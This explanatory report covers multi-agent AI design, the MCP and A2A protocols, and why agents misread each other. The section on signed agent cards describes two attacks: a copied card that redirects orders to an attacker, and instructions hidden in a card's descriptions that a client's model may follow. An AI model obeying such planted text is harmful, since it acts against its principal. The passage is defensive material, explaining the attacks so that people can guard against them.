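# Building multi-agent AI systems: interoperability, emergent communication and controllability

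## What is a multi-agent AI system, and what makes one hard to build?

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions or messages affect one another. An agent here is a program that works towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with a tool such as a search engine, database or code editor, and reading the result. In *A Survey on Challenges and Emerging Frontiers of Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen-Thi-Mai, Nguyen-Thi-Van and colleagues trace the field from research on distributed problem solving in the 1970s and 1980s, through the first standard languages for software agents in the 1990s and the learning agents of the 2010s, to present systems in which a large language model does the planning. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text.

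### Agents and the people behind them

The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once and from a program that runs through fixed steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a language model and the software around it, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back in. One design can have many running copies, and each counts as a separate agent because it has its own context window, the text the model works from when it produces its next step. Apart from what the model learned in training, an agent has only the information in that window and whatever its tools can fetch into it. Verbs like "plan" and "negotiate" describe the output of such programs, and Reid and colleagues, who use these verbs, explicitly warn that they do not imply human-like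 understanding or intent.

An agent acts on the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. Ten agents inside one firm may all have the same principal. When a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, there are two principals who want different things from the deal. Each can switch off only its own agent.

Agents affect each other mostly through messages, which may be sentences, structured data or bare numbers. They can also affect each other without messages, as when one agent edits a calendar or a code file that another later reads. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that hardly any of them connected agents across business functions on purpose. They also found that agents working for different employees could still affect each other through shared documents, so a firm can have a multi-agent system without intending to build one.

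A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines it as specifying the format, sequence and meaning of those messages, so that software from different makers can work together. HTTP, which carries web pages, is a familiar example. Two protocols for agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects them to one another.

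### Who can see what

Whoever builds a multi-agent system decides which agents may write to which, and that decision also settles much of what each agent can know.

In a very common arrangement, an orchestrator splits up the job, hands the parts to worker agents and collects the results. The workers have no links to each other. Each worker sees its instructions and whatever it finds out through its own actions. It sees the other workers' tasks and results, and the conversation in which the user explained what the job was for, only if the orchestrator passes them on. The orchestrator has the widest view, but it sees the workers' progress only through their reports. What a worker tried and abandoned normally stays in its own context window.

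Agents can also work as peers that message each other directly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines the fully connected version as the set of links $(a_i, a_j)$ for all $i \neq j$, meaning that every agent can reach every other. Each agent sees only the messages it sent or received. Ten peers form 45 pairs, and each agent belongs to nine of them, so it can't see messages within the other 36. Nobody sees all the messages unless the builder keeps a log.

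The peers can instead write to a shared board, which older literature calls a blackboard. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a common store that agents read from and write to without waiting for one another. Every agent can see every post, but not the work behind it or how other agents interpreted it. An agent that hasn't checked the board recently may also be acting on old information.

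One product can include all of these arrangements. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, part of the manual for the company's programming assistant, describes "subagents" that do a piece of work and return the result to the agent that called them. It also describes "teammates", an experimental feature that is off by default. Teammates send each other messages by name, and each has its own mailbox file. In most set-ups they also share a task list, where they can see what is pending, in progress or done and claim the next free item. A new teammate loads the project's general instructions and receives a starting prompt from the team's lead, but not the lead's conversation history. These arrangements overlap, since some subagents can also message each other, and a team of peers still has a lead, which alone can manage the team.

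That last detail matters because the links between agents do not determine who decides. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats links and authority as separate choices. The links form a directed graph, in which an arrow from $u$ to $v$ permits agent $u$ to write to agent $v$. Authority is set for each class of decision, by naming either one agent with the final word or a way of combining several opinions, such as a vote. Two teams can therefore have identical arrows but assign authority differently. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists six recurring layouts and notes that systems in production typically combine two or three.

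### One message, three layers

Suppose a furniture maker runs a planning agent that keeps the workshop stocked, and a supplier of hinges runs a sales agent. The planning agent sends this:

```
sender:     furniture-planner
recipient:  hinge-supplier
purpose:    QUERY
content:    item: H-40 hinge
            quantity: 400
            needed_by: 2026-10-16
```

The form of the message is everything that software can check without any information about hinges, such as whether the sender and recipient are included, the fields have the expected names, the quantity is a number and the date field contains a date. A message with bad form fails at once, and usually visibly.

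The purpose line states what the sender wants done. QUERY means that the sender is asking for information. If the planning agent had written REQUEST instead and changed nothing else, the supplier's agent would have had an order to fill. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, where a speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising or asking. Designers of software agents adopted it early. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language of the early 1990s included a set of these labels, such as "ask" and "tell", which the field still calls performatives.

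The meaning is what the content refers to in the world, and the two agents can interpret it differently without noticing. Say the supplier sells hinges in boxes of ten. Its agent reads 400 as the number of boxes and "needed_by" as the day the goods leave the warehouse. It replies that the item is available. The reply is correctly formatted, and both agents correctly treat it as an answer and not yet a sale. The planning agent then places its order. It expects 400 hinges to arrive on Friday, but the supplier ships 4,000 that day.

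*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by researchers at Cisco, draws the same distinctions. It puts a message's form and purpose in one layer of network software and its meaning in a layer above. In its example, any program following the protocol could parse a request for a flight to New York "next Tuesday", but the request doesn't specify which airport the traveller wants.

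Agents that run on language models often write ordinary sentences instead of using labelled fields. "We need 400 hinges by Friday" combines all three layers in one line, so the recipient has to infer whether the message is a question, an order or a piece of information.

### Agents that learn to signal and agents that already have a language

Two lines of research meet in this subject, and they start from opposite ends.

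In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Picture two robots clearing a warehouse, each with a camera that shows only its own aisle. That is partial observation: each agent receives a fragment of the situation. The reward is a number that comes back after each step, say one point for every parcel that reaches the door, and in the cooperative case both robots receive the same number. A policy is the rule by which a robot picks its next action. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) defines it as a mapping from the agent's own history of actions and observations to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In symbols, at time $t$ agent $i$ draws its action from its policy $\pi_i$:

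$$a_i^t \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid \tau_i^t), \qquad \tau_i^t = (o_i^0, a_i^0, \ldots, o_i^t)$$

Here $o$ stands for an observation, $a$ for an action, and $\tau_i^t$ for everything that agent $i$ has seen and done so far. Training searches for the set of policies with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this set-up a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *SACHI* (2026) locates its central difficulty in a mismatch: the reward depends on what all the agents do together, while each must choose from its own history, without access to what its teammates see, remember or are about to do.

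Messages can narrow that gap. The designer gives each robot a channel, and whatever one robot sends becomes part of what the other observes. The signal may be a symbol from a small set or a list of numbers, and the designer doesn't assign it a meaning. If one robot happens to send a certain signal when its aisle is blocked, and the other happens to turn back, the reward goes up and training strengthens both habits. When agents develop shared meanings in this way, it is called emergent communication. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes experiments in which the symbols also start with no prescribed meaning and the agents come to agree on useful ones.

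Unlike those robots, agents built on language models start with a shared language. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents that develop a protocol from scratch with agents that draw on what they learned from human language beforehand. Two language-model agents from different makers can exchange English sentences the first time they interact, and a person can read them. Their goals usually come as written instructions, and there may be no single score for the whole team. Partial observation is still a problem, because an agent that never received the lead's conversation history is missing information, much as a robot is when it cannot see into the next aisle.

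Multi-agent systems are better distinguished by where their signals got their meaning than by whether they use reinforcement learning. People may have fixed that meaning before the agents met, or it may have developed as the agents interacted, and many systems have some of each. Reinforcement learning doesn't separate the two kinds, because AI companies also use it to make language models better at long tasks with tools, and some designs combine language-model agents with multi-agent reinforcement learning. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), by Ma and colleagues, describes a design for economic decisions with three stages. One extracts trends from figures, one exchanges messages in ordinary language with other agents, and one feeds the trends and messages into a policy that has learned from reward.

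### Four difficulties

**Reliable understanding.** Agents must interpret all three layers of a message in the same way, even though different people may have built them on different models for different principals. A single agent can misread its principal, but it doesn't have to hand half-finished work to other agents, so there are fewer points at which misunderstandings can occur.

**Adaptation.** A team's way of communicating has to keep working when its members, tools or task change. This is hard because the members may also be learning. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each agent influences both the environment and how the other agents learn. A habit that suits a partner's behaviour may therefore stop suiting it as the partner changes. A lone agent can also face a changing environment, but that environment doesn't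 usually contain other learners that adapt to what it does.

**Readability.** People responsible for a system need to understand what its agents tell each other. This is hard because the volume of messages can grow faster than the number of agents, the record is spread across many context windows, and agents that work together for long enough may develop abbreviations that outsiders can't understand. A single agent's record may also be long and hard to follow, but it is all in one place, and the agent has no partner with whom to develop a private shorthand.

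**Limits.** The group has to stay within the bounds that people set for it, and people must be able to redirect or stop it. Controllability is the degree to which they can do this. Delegation makes control harder, because an agent that hands a task to another also hands over some of its permissions, and the second agent may assume that someone authorised the request. Actions by different agents that are harmless individually can also add up to an outcome that no principal would have allowed. With a single agent, the principal can check one series of actions against one set of permissions, and the agent cannot get around a restriction by passing a forbidden step to another agent.

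## What do today's agent protocols standardise?

The two main agent protocols, MCP for tools and A2A for other agents, standardise how programs list what they offer, send requests, and report whether the work is finished. They don't standardise what a request means, so the agents have to interpret it. A single job often uses both, because an agent that receives work over A2A may then call its own tools over MCP.

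### From agent to tool: MCP

Anthropic released MCP in late 2024 to reduce the need for custom connectors. A firm with five AI assistants and twenty internal systems could need a hundred connectors, one for each pair of assistant and system. With MCP, the firm needs 25 pieces of software, one server for each system and one client for each assistant. A server is a program that offers the system's functions in a standard form, and a client can connect to any such server.

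The client first requests a list of the server's tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments the tool accepts. The client puts these entries into the model's context window. When the model's output selects a tool and fills in the arguments, the client sends the call to the server and adds the result to the context window. The furniture maker's planning agent might call `check_stock` with the argument "H-40" and get back 60.

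In earlier versions of MCP, a client and server began with a handshake and then shared a session, so the server had to store information about each client between calls. This was awkward for large services, which spread incoming requests over many machines. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, drops both the handshake and the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any of the machines can answer it.

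Some tasks, such as completing a half-finished order, still need information kept from one call to the next. The server can issue a handle, much like a ticket number, which the model passes back as an argument in its next call. The project's developers found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another.

If a server needs more information during a call, it now returns a result marked `input_required` with its questions. The client then repeats the original call with the answers attached. Supabase, a database company, says in the same announcement that this will let its tools check with the user before running a query that deletes data.

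The tool's name is also sent in a header, outside the body of the message, so a firm's gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the body. The drawback is that the name now appears in two places, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap of November 2026 notes that servers have to check that the two copies match.

### Why A2A treats the other agent as opaque

An MCP client receives an exact description of the arguments a tool takes, but an A2A client receives much less detail about the other agent. Ghumare (2026) explains in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the protocol assumes the client will never see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution" and lists it as a guiding principle.

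The assumption suits agents with different principals. A hinge supplier has no reason to show customers' agents how it sets its prices, and it may want to replace its model without asking customers to change their software. If the planning agent relied on the internal workings of the supplier's agent, each replacement could break the connection.

Opacity also limits what the client can check. The client can see the supplier's own report that a task is completed and can inspect whatever came back, but it can't see how the supplier's agent did the work.

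A2A therefore standardises only what passes between the two agents, using four kinds of object. An agent card describes an agent and how to reach it. A message carries content in one direction. A task is a piece of work with its own identifier and state, and an artifact is something the task produced.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the planning agent has never dealt with this hinge supplier and wants to place an order.

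It starts by fetching the supplier's agent card from a fixed path on the supplier's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card is normally public, while the address that accepts orders requires the client to authenticate itself. In simplified form, the card might look like this:

```
name:          hinge-supplier
skills:        order_hinges: "Quotes and supplies cabinet hinges"
               example: "I need H-40 hinges by Friday"
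capabilities:  streaming: true
               pushNotifications: false
interfaces:    1. gRPC       version 1.0
               2. JSON-RPC   version 1.0
               3. JSON-RPC   version 0.3
```

The planning agent reads the skills to decide whether this supplier can do the job. A2A defines a skill only by a name, a description, tags and examples, so the decision depends on how the planning agent's model interprets them.

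The client then chooses an interface. A binding is a way of encoding A2A's operations for transmission. Version 1.0 has three standard bindings, JSON-RPC, gRPC and ordinary web requests carrying JSON, and the specification requires all three to offer the same functions. The card lists the supplier's interfaces in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. If the planning agent supports only JSON-RPC, it skips the first entry and uses the second. If it supports none of the listed interfaces, the attempt ends.

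The planning agent then sends its message with the header `A2A-Version: 1.0`. The message has an identifier and one or more parts, which can hold text, raw data, a link to a file or structured data. The supplier's agent can answer a simple question with a direct message. For an order, it would more likely create a task and return the task's identifier. It may also assign a context identifier, which groups this task with later ones in the same conversation.

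By default, the planning agent now waits until the task ends or needs something from it. Ghumare warns that this suits a five-second answer but not a twenty-minute research job, where the connection may time out. The specification is inconsistent because its description of the send operation requires an immediate return, while its description of the settings makes waiting the default. A client can avoid the problem by requesting an immediate return.

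If the connection is lost before the planning agent receives a reply, it can't tell whether the supplier's agent received the order. Sending the order again might produce a second delivery. The specification allows agents to use the message identifier to spot duplicates but doesn't require them to.

The task then moves through a set of states, and the state determines what the client can do:

| State of the task | What it means | What the client can do |
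|---|---|---|
| Submitted, working | The agent has received the task or is doing it | Wait, or request cancellation |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Send another message with the same task identifier |
| Authorisation required | The agent needs a credential or someone's approval | Provide it, negotiate, refuse, or pass the request on |
| Completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | The task is over | Start a new task |

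Version 1.0 has a ninth state, "unspecified", as a placeholder. A client can follow the task by polling (asking repeatedly for its state), by keeping a connection open for a stream of updates, or by registering an address where the agent can send notifications. This supplier's card rules out notifications. A request to cancel may fail because the agent has already finished or cannot stop at that stage.

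A2A's "input required" state lets the supplier's agent ask whether 400 means single hinges or boxes of ten. Asking would prevent the delivery of 4,000 hinges described earlier, but only if the agent's model treats the number as ambiguous, because A2A cannot detect that a question is needed.

A request for authorisation can pass through several agents. Say the supplier's agent hands the delivery to a courier's agent, which needs approval for a Saturday surcharge. The courier's agent sets its task to "authorisation required". The supplier's agent is the client for that task and can't approve the charge, so it sets its own task to the same state. The request then reaches the planning agent, which can ask someone at the furniture maker for approval.

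According to Ghumare, credentials should travel by a separate channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent along the chain could read a password sent in the messages. Ghumare adds that entering the state does not grant permission, and that an agent must not assume a credential it received during one interruption covers later messages on the same task.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the A2A specification deliberately doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If someone at the furniture maker approves the Saturday surcharge, A2A has no standard way to record that the approval covers one delivery and not every Saturday from then on. AGNTCY, an open-source project, has an interest in this gap because it develops identity software to fill it, but the gap matters for any group that delegates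 work.

The A2A Project already had an "auth-required" state in version 0.2.1, for when an agent needed credentials for another system mid-task, although both AGNTCY and Ghumare present the authorisation state as new in version 1.0.

When the supplier's agent finishes, it attaches an artifact, such as an order confirmation, and sets the task to "completed". The planning agent can't reopen the task. To change the quantity, it has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one and share its context identifier.

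### What a signed card proves

All of these steps depend on the card, because it determines where the planning agent sends its order. Ghumare describes two attacks identified by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In the first, an attacker copies a trusted supplier's card and changes only the address, so that orders go to the attacker. In the second, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples. The client's software places that text in the model's context window, where the model may follow the instructions.

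A digital signature lets the planning agent detect changes to the card. The supplier's software first puts the card into a canonical form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then computes a signature from those bytes with a private key that only the supplier holds. The planning agent's software puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered the address since the supplier signed the card, the check fails.

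A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact card, but not who that holder is. An attacker can create a key pair, sign a fraudulent card and publish the public key alongside it. The signature's header can include an address for the public key, so a client that trusts whatever key it finds there will accept the attacker's card as valid. To connect a key to a real company, the client needs an independent source, such as a list of approved suppliers that its principal maintains.

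Even if the key belongs to the real supplier, the client cannot fully rely on the card. The supplier may exaggerate what its agent can do. The card may contain text that misleads the client's model, and the signature would still be valid. The supplier can also replace the model behind the agent without changing the card.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) says that signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare's guide, which the same foundation published two weeks later, is more careful and safer to build on. It tells developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

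### When the protocol changes: A2A 0.3 to 1.0

A shared protocol helps only if both sides use compatible versions of it. The A2A project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and the new version changed many of the details that software written for 0.3 relied on. Ghumare lists the differences, among them these:

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to reach the agent | One `url` field | An ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |
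| Sending a message | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| A task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Type of content | A label called `kind` | The name of the field that holds the content |

None of these changes alters what a message means. `working` and `TASK_STATE_WORKING` mean the same thing, but a program that checks for the first won't recognise the second. Changes to the card cause trouble especially early, because a client has to read the card to find out which versions the agent supports. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum about testing old and new software together, uses the card's new structure as its example of a change that breaks older clients.

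An agent must treat a request without the version header as version 0.3, because clients built for 0.3 don't have to send the header. If agents assumed the latest version, they would misread requests from those clients. But if a developer builds a client for 1.0 and forgets the header, an agent that supports only 1.0 will reject its requests with a version error. An agent that supports both versions may process them under the 0.3 rules.

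To serve both kinds of client, an agent's card lists each interface twice, once for each version, and its software runs in a compatibility mode. An example from the project's Python kit has six entries, for three bindings in two versions each. In the description of their talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe, two A2A maintainers call the breaking changes unavoidable and say this arrangement lets developers move gradually instead of all switching at once. However, somebody has to maintain and test the old interface for as long as old clients remain.

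Version 1.0 also enforces rules that earlier software did not. A 0.3 server accepted an agent that mixed a direct reply with task updates, but a 1.0 server treats this as an error. Ghumare calls this the most common migration problem in real agents, and a developer may not notice it until the agent is running.

Most developers implement the specification through a software kit for their programming language, so they have to wait for the kit's maintainers to update it. The JavaScript kit reached general release on 22 July 2026, more than four months after the specification froze. *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released* reports that the Java developers at Quarkus had to add a separate compatibility layer to handle renamed calls and changed paths.

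Commercial products can also lag behind the protocol. Corti's *A2A Protocol*, from the healthcare AI company's platform documentation, warns that version 1 of the company's own interface implements A2A version 0.3. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* also documents cards in the 0.3 format. Two products that both "support A2A" may therefore be unable to exchange messages until one adds the other's version.

MCP's maintainers made similarly disruptive changes in July 2026, but they published trial versions of the kits beforehand, and all four kits in their top support tier worked with the new specification on the day it came out. The Model Context Protocol changelog also sets a minimum of twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it. A client can query a server for the versions it supports, and the server returns a specific error if a request uses an unsupported version. Developers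 still had to rewrite software that depended on sessions, but they had the tools to do it sooner.

### Other protocols: one merger and one different design

IBM's protocol for messages between agents, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), merged into A2A in August 2025. Developers no longer had to choose between two standards that did much the same job, and A2A was left as the main candidate for communication between agents from different companies.

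The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open-source project, differs from A2A mainly in how it handles identity. It uses decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. Each identifier points to a document containing the agent's public keys, so another agent can check that a message came from the identifier's holder without relying on a shared platform to issue accounts. As with signed cards, this shows that the agent controls a key but doesn't show that it is honest. ANP also includes a stage in which two agents can negotiate the protocol for the rest of their exchange, whereas A2A has a fixed set of operations.

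### Who runs the standards

MCP and A2A each began inside a single company and now belong to the same foundation. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Later that year, Anthropic donated MCP to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. A2A joined it there on 17 August 2026. Firms that build on either protocol benefit because no single vendor controls the next breaking change. Breaking changes can still happen, and MCP's maintainers made their largest changes after the move.

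Established standards bodies are involved mostly in how the protocols prove identity and permission. MCP's authorisation method assumes that a person with a web browser is present to consent. The Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent, or an agent that has created others and should give them less authority than it has. The maintainers plan to work on this with two groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The OAuth group is responsible for the common method of letting one program act on a user's account with another, and the WIMSE group works on identities for software that runs without a person present. The next MCP release is due on 30 March 2027, and the roadmap describes its contents as current thinking, not firm commitments.

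A W3C community group is discussing protocols for agents. It can publish proposals, but these don't have the status of W3C standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Around the same time, it issued a request for information about the security of agents and a concept paper on their identity and authorisation. NIST sought comments from industry on both documents, and neither set testable requirements for agents.

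### Support and measured use

Claims about A2A's uptake mostly count supporters. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reports over 100 technology companies, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* reports more than 150 organisations. A company can support a standard by joining the project or adding an option to a product, even if hardly any customers use it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all let customers run A2A agents on their cloud platforms, but that doesn't show how much traffic the protocol carries.

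The Agentic AI Foundation names some specific deployments. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, is connecting to Huawei's assistant and others so that users can start a message or call through them. These examples are better evidence than a list of supporters because they show which agents communicate and for what purpose. The foundation doesn't report how many people use these deployments or how many tasks succeed.

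More figures are available for MCP, but most are download counts. The project's July announcement reported nearly half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Forkast, a trade news site, reported over 97 million a month for two of the kits. If Forkast used an older number, the fourfold growth would explain most of the difference. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems can download the same kit again each time they rebuild a program.

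Forkast also cites a survey by Stacklok, which sells software for managing MCP servers, in which 41 percent of software organisations had MCP in limited or broad production. This comes closer to measuring use, although "limited" could mean a single team. The most direct figure in the July announcement comes from Honeycomb, a maker of software-monitoring tools, which reports that agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries on its service each month. Although this is one company's account of its own product, it measures actual use by agents.

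### What the protocols leave out

A2A has no standard registry where the planning agent could search for hinge suppliers, though it can fetch a supplier's card if it already has the supplier's web address. A firm has to build an index or buy access to one, and whoever runs that index decides which agents others can find. MCP does have a central registry, and Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) reported that it had close to two thousand entries within a few months of the registry's launch.

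A2A also doesn't cover payment. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a separate protocol for authorising payments, which runs alongside A2A. Agents must therefore also agree on how to authorise payment, even for a completely standard order of hinges.

Tracing is harder to fix. Suppose the 4,000 hinges arrive and the furniture maker wants to trace where the order went wrong. The planning agent sent its request to the supplier's agent over A2A. The supplier's agent then called a stock system over MCP and passed the delivery to a courier. Each step may have its own log, so an investigator needs some way to match the entries.

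A common way to trace a request across programs is to attach an identifier to it and have every program copy that identifier into the requests that follow. The July 2026 MCP specification documents how to do this with OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does. A2A gives every task an identifier, and its Python kit has an optional OpenTelemetry component. Ghumare nevertheless lists observability among the gaps developers complain about, because the layers are still instrumented separately and a single request can pass through several.

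Better software could carry one identifier through the whole chain, but the furniture maker would still have only its own log. The supplier's log would record whether its agent read 400 as hinges or boxes, but the supplier doesn't have to share it because A2A treats agents as opaque.

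## Why can agents share a protocol and still misunderstand each other?

Ghumare lists the lack of semantics for skills among A2A's gaps. An agent card describes a skill in only a few words, so a developer matching tasks to agents must either rely on a model's judgement or write a routing table by hand. Either way, the match depends on how the model or the developer interprets those words.

Semantic agreement means that two agents apply the same term to the same cases. Without it, an exchange can fail even when every message is valid.

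### An urgent order

Suppose the hinge supplier's terms promise next-day arrival for urgent orders. The supplier has told its agent that an order is urgent when the customer's production has stopped, but the furniture maker has told its planning agent that an order is urgent when the workshop will run out of hinges before the next regular delivery.

| Situation at the workshop | Planning agent | Supplier's agent |
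|---|---|---|
| Production has stopped for lack of hinges | Urgent | Urgent |
| Hinges will run out before the next regular delivery | Urgent | Not urgent |
| Hinges will last past the next regular delivery | Not urgent | Not urgent |

On Wednesday morning, a workshop has enough hinges for two days, and the supplier's next regular van comes on Monday. The workshop's planning agent reports the stock level and orders 400 hinges. The supplier's agent accepts the order on its usual terms, which include next-day delivery for urgent orders. The planning agent assumes the order counts as urgent and records a delivery for Thursday, but the supplier's agent treats it as routine and books Monday's van. The workshop has no hinges on Friday.

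Both agents treated the message as an order, and the supplier kept to its terms as its agent applied them. A trial order might not have exposed the problem either. If the furniture maker had placed one while production was stopped, the hinges would have arrived the next day.

### Defining a message by what its sender believes

Agent designers worked on meaning long before language models, starting with the purpose of a message, such as informing, requesting or agreeing. KQML, a language from the early 1990s, had labels such as "ask" and "tell" but at first defined them only informally. Projects interpreted the labels differently, and the language split into dialects. Researchers later tried to define the labels precisely by describing the beliefs and intentions of the agents that use them.

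The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, built its own language, FIPA-ACL, on the same idea. In its library of message types, FIPA (2002) defines "inform", which agent $i$ sends to agent $j$ with content $\varphi$, by a precondition and an intended effect:

$$\text{precondition: } B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi) \qquad \text{effect: } B_j\varphi$$

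$B_i\varphi$ means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. $\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ already believes $\varphi$ or its negation, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\varphi$ means that $j$ leans one way without being sure. Agent $i$ may therefore inform $j$ of $\varphi$ only if $i$ believes $\varphi$ and doesn't think $j$ already has a view on it. Whether $j$ comes to believe $\varphi$ depends on how far $j$ trusts $i$.

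FIPA built other message types out of "inform". To "agree" is to inform another agent that one intends to carry out an action once a stated condition holds. One of the standard's examples resembles the hinge order. An agent asks another to deliver a box, and the other agrees but adds that the order has low priority. The standard defines agreeing but not how long a low-priority box may wait, and neither message refers to a vocabulary that would specify this.

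Every FIPA agent had to support one message type, "not-understood", which a recipient could send when it didn't recognise a vocabulary. This message wouldn't have helped the furniture maker, because both agents recognised the word "urgent".

### An outsider cannot check a belief

A standard is of little use if nobody can test whether a program complies with it. Wooldridge (1999) observed in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* that testing the form of messages is trivial, but that testing FIPA's "inform" requires establishing what the sending program believes. Nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs and intentions to programs. Most programs have no data structure labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists of beliefs may still act differently.

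In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh made the same objection about agents that differ in design and act independently. There is no uniform way to determine their beliefs and intentions, so definitions based on them don't suit most multi-agent applications. FIPA's definitions also assume that agents are sincere, which is a serious limitation for a language meant to support buying and selling. According to a footnote in the standard, an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but such cases are out of scope.

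Wooldridge's remedy was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that refers only to the states of programs. A program knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the program's variables have the same values as now and it is at the same point in its code. For example, a stock program whose counter reads 60 knows that the warehouse holds at least 60 hinges only if the system can never reach a state where the counter reads 60 and the warehouse holds fewer. A developer who has all the code can try to prove this. The furniture maker doesn't have the supplier's code, and A2A is designed on the assumption that it never will. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) defines formal meanings for messages inside one agent-oriented programming language, which helps somewhat if all the agents are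 written in that language.

Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. When the supplier's agent accepts an order for Thursday, the supplier owes the furniture maker hinges by Thursday, whatever its agent believed. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction owes the price even if they didn't mean to pay. An observer can check whether the supplier kept its commitment using only the messages and the delivery record, so the supplier can keep its agent's workings secret.

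For agents with different principals, commitments are the better foundation, because people can check and enforce them. But they don't settle the dispute over Wednesday's order, because the supplier committed itself to next-day arrival for urgent orders and can argue that it kept its word. The firms still have to argue about what "urgent" meant, though no longer about what an agent believed. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained that semantics had monopolised the debate over agent languages, at the expense of practical issues that developers had to resolve to build robust systems.

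### Writing the vocabulary down

Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) define an ontology, in their course notes, as a formal specification of a set of terms. Besides listing words, an ontology can include rules that restrict what the words mean. A rule for the hinge trade might be:

$$\text{urgent}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{runs out}(x) < \text{next regular delivery}(x)$$

If both agents' software applied this rule to the same stock figures, they would classify Wednesday's order in the same way.

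FIPA's model of communication assumed that two agents share an ontology for whatever they discuss. Its ontology service specification (FIPA, 2000) described how agents from different makers might obtain one. A dedicated "ontology agent" would store ontologies, answer queries about terms and translate between vocabularies. In one scenario, two databases list aircraft parts, and a field called "name" in one is called "nomenclature" in the other. In another, a designer writes a French version of an American ontology of cars and supplies the exact mapping between the two.

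All this is skilled manual work, and it grows with the number of firms. Twenty firms with their own vocabularies form 190 pairs, and each pair needs a mapping. A common ontology reduces this to twenty mappings, but all twenty firms then have to agree on the common terms and revise them as the trade changes. Sometimes no exact mapping exists. If one firm has two grades of urgency and another has three, at least one grade has no counterpart. FIPA admitted that translating between ontologies and finding a shared one were "in general very difficult and not always possible to realize", and it allowed an ontology agent to reply that it couldn't do so.

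### Do language models make this unnecessary?

A language model can match "nomenclature" with "name", or *voiture* with "car", without a hand-written mapping. It can use a skill description that isn't in formal notation, and it can ask the other agent what "urgent" covers. This removes much of the work that ontologies required. Without these abilities, agents could hardly use A2A's loosely described skills.

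But knowing English isn't enough for a model to decide whether a workshop with two days' supply of hinges has an urgent need. The two firms answered that question differently in their instructions, so models that follow those instructions perfectly will reproduce the disagreement. A model's fluency can also hide a gap in its understanding. A FIPA agent that lacked a vocabulary could send "not-understood", whereas a language model can nearly always produce a plausible interpretation.

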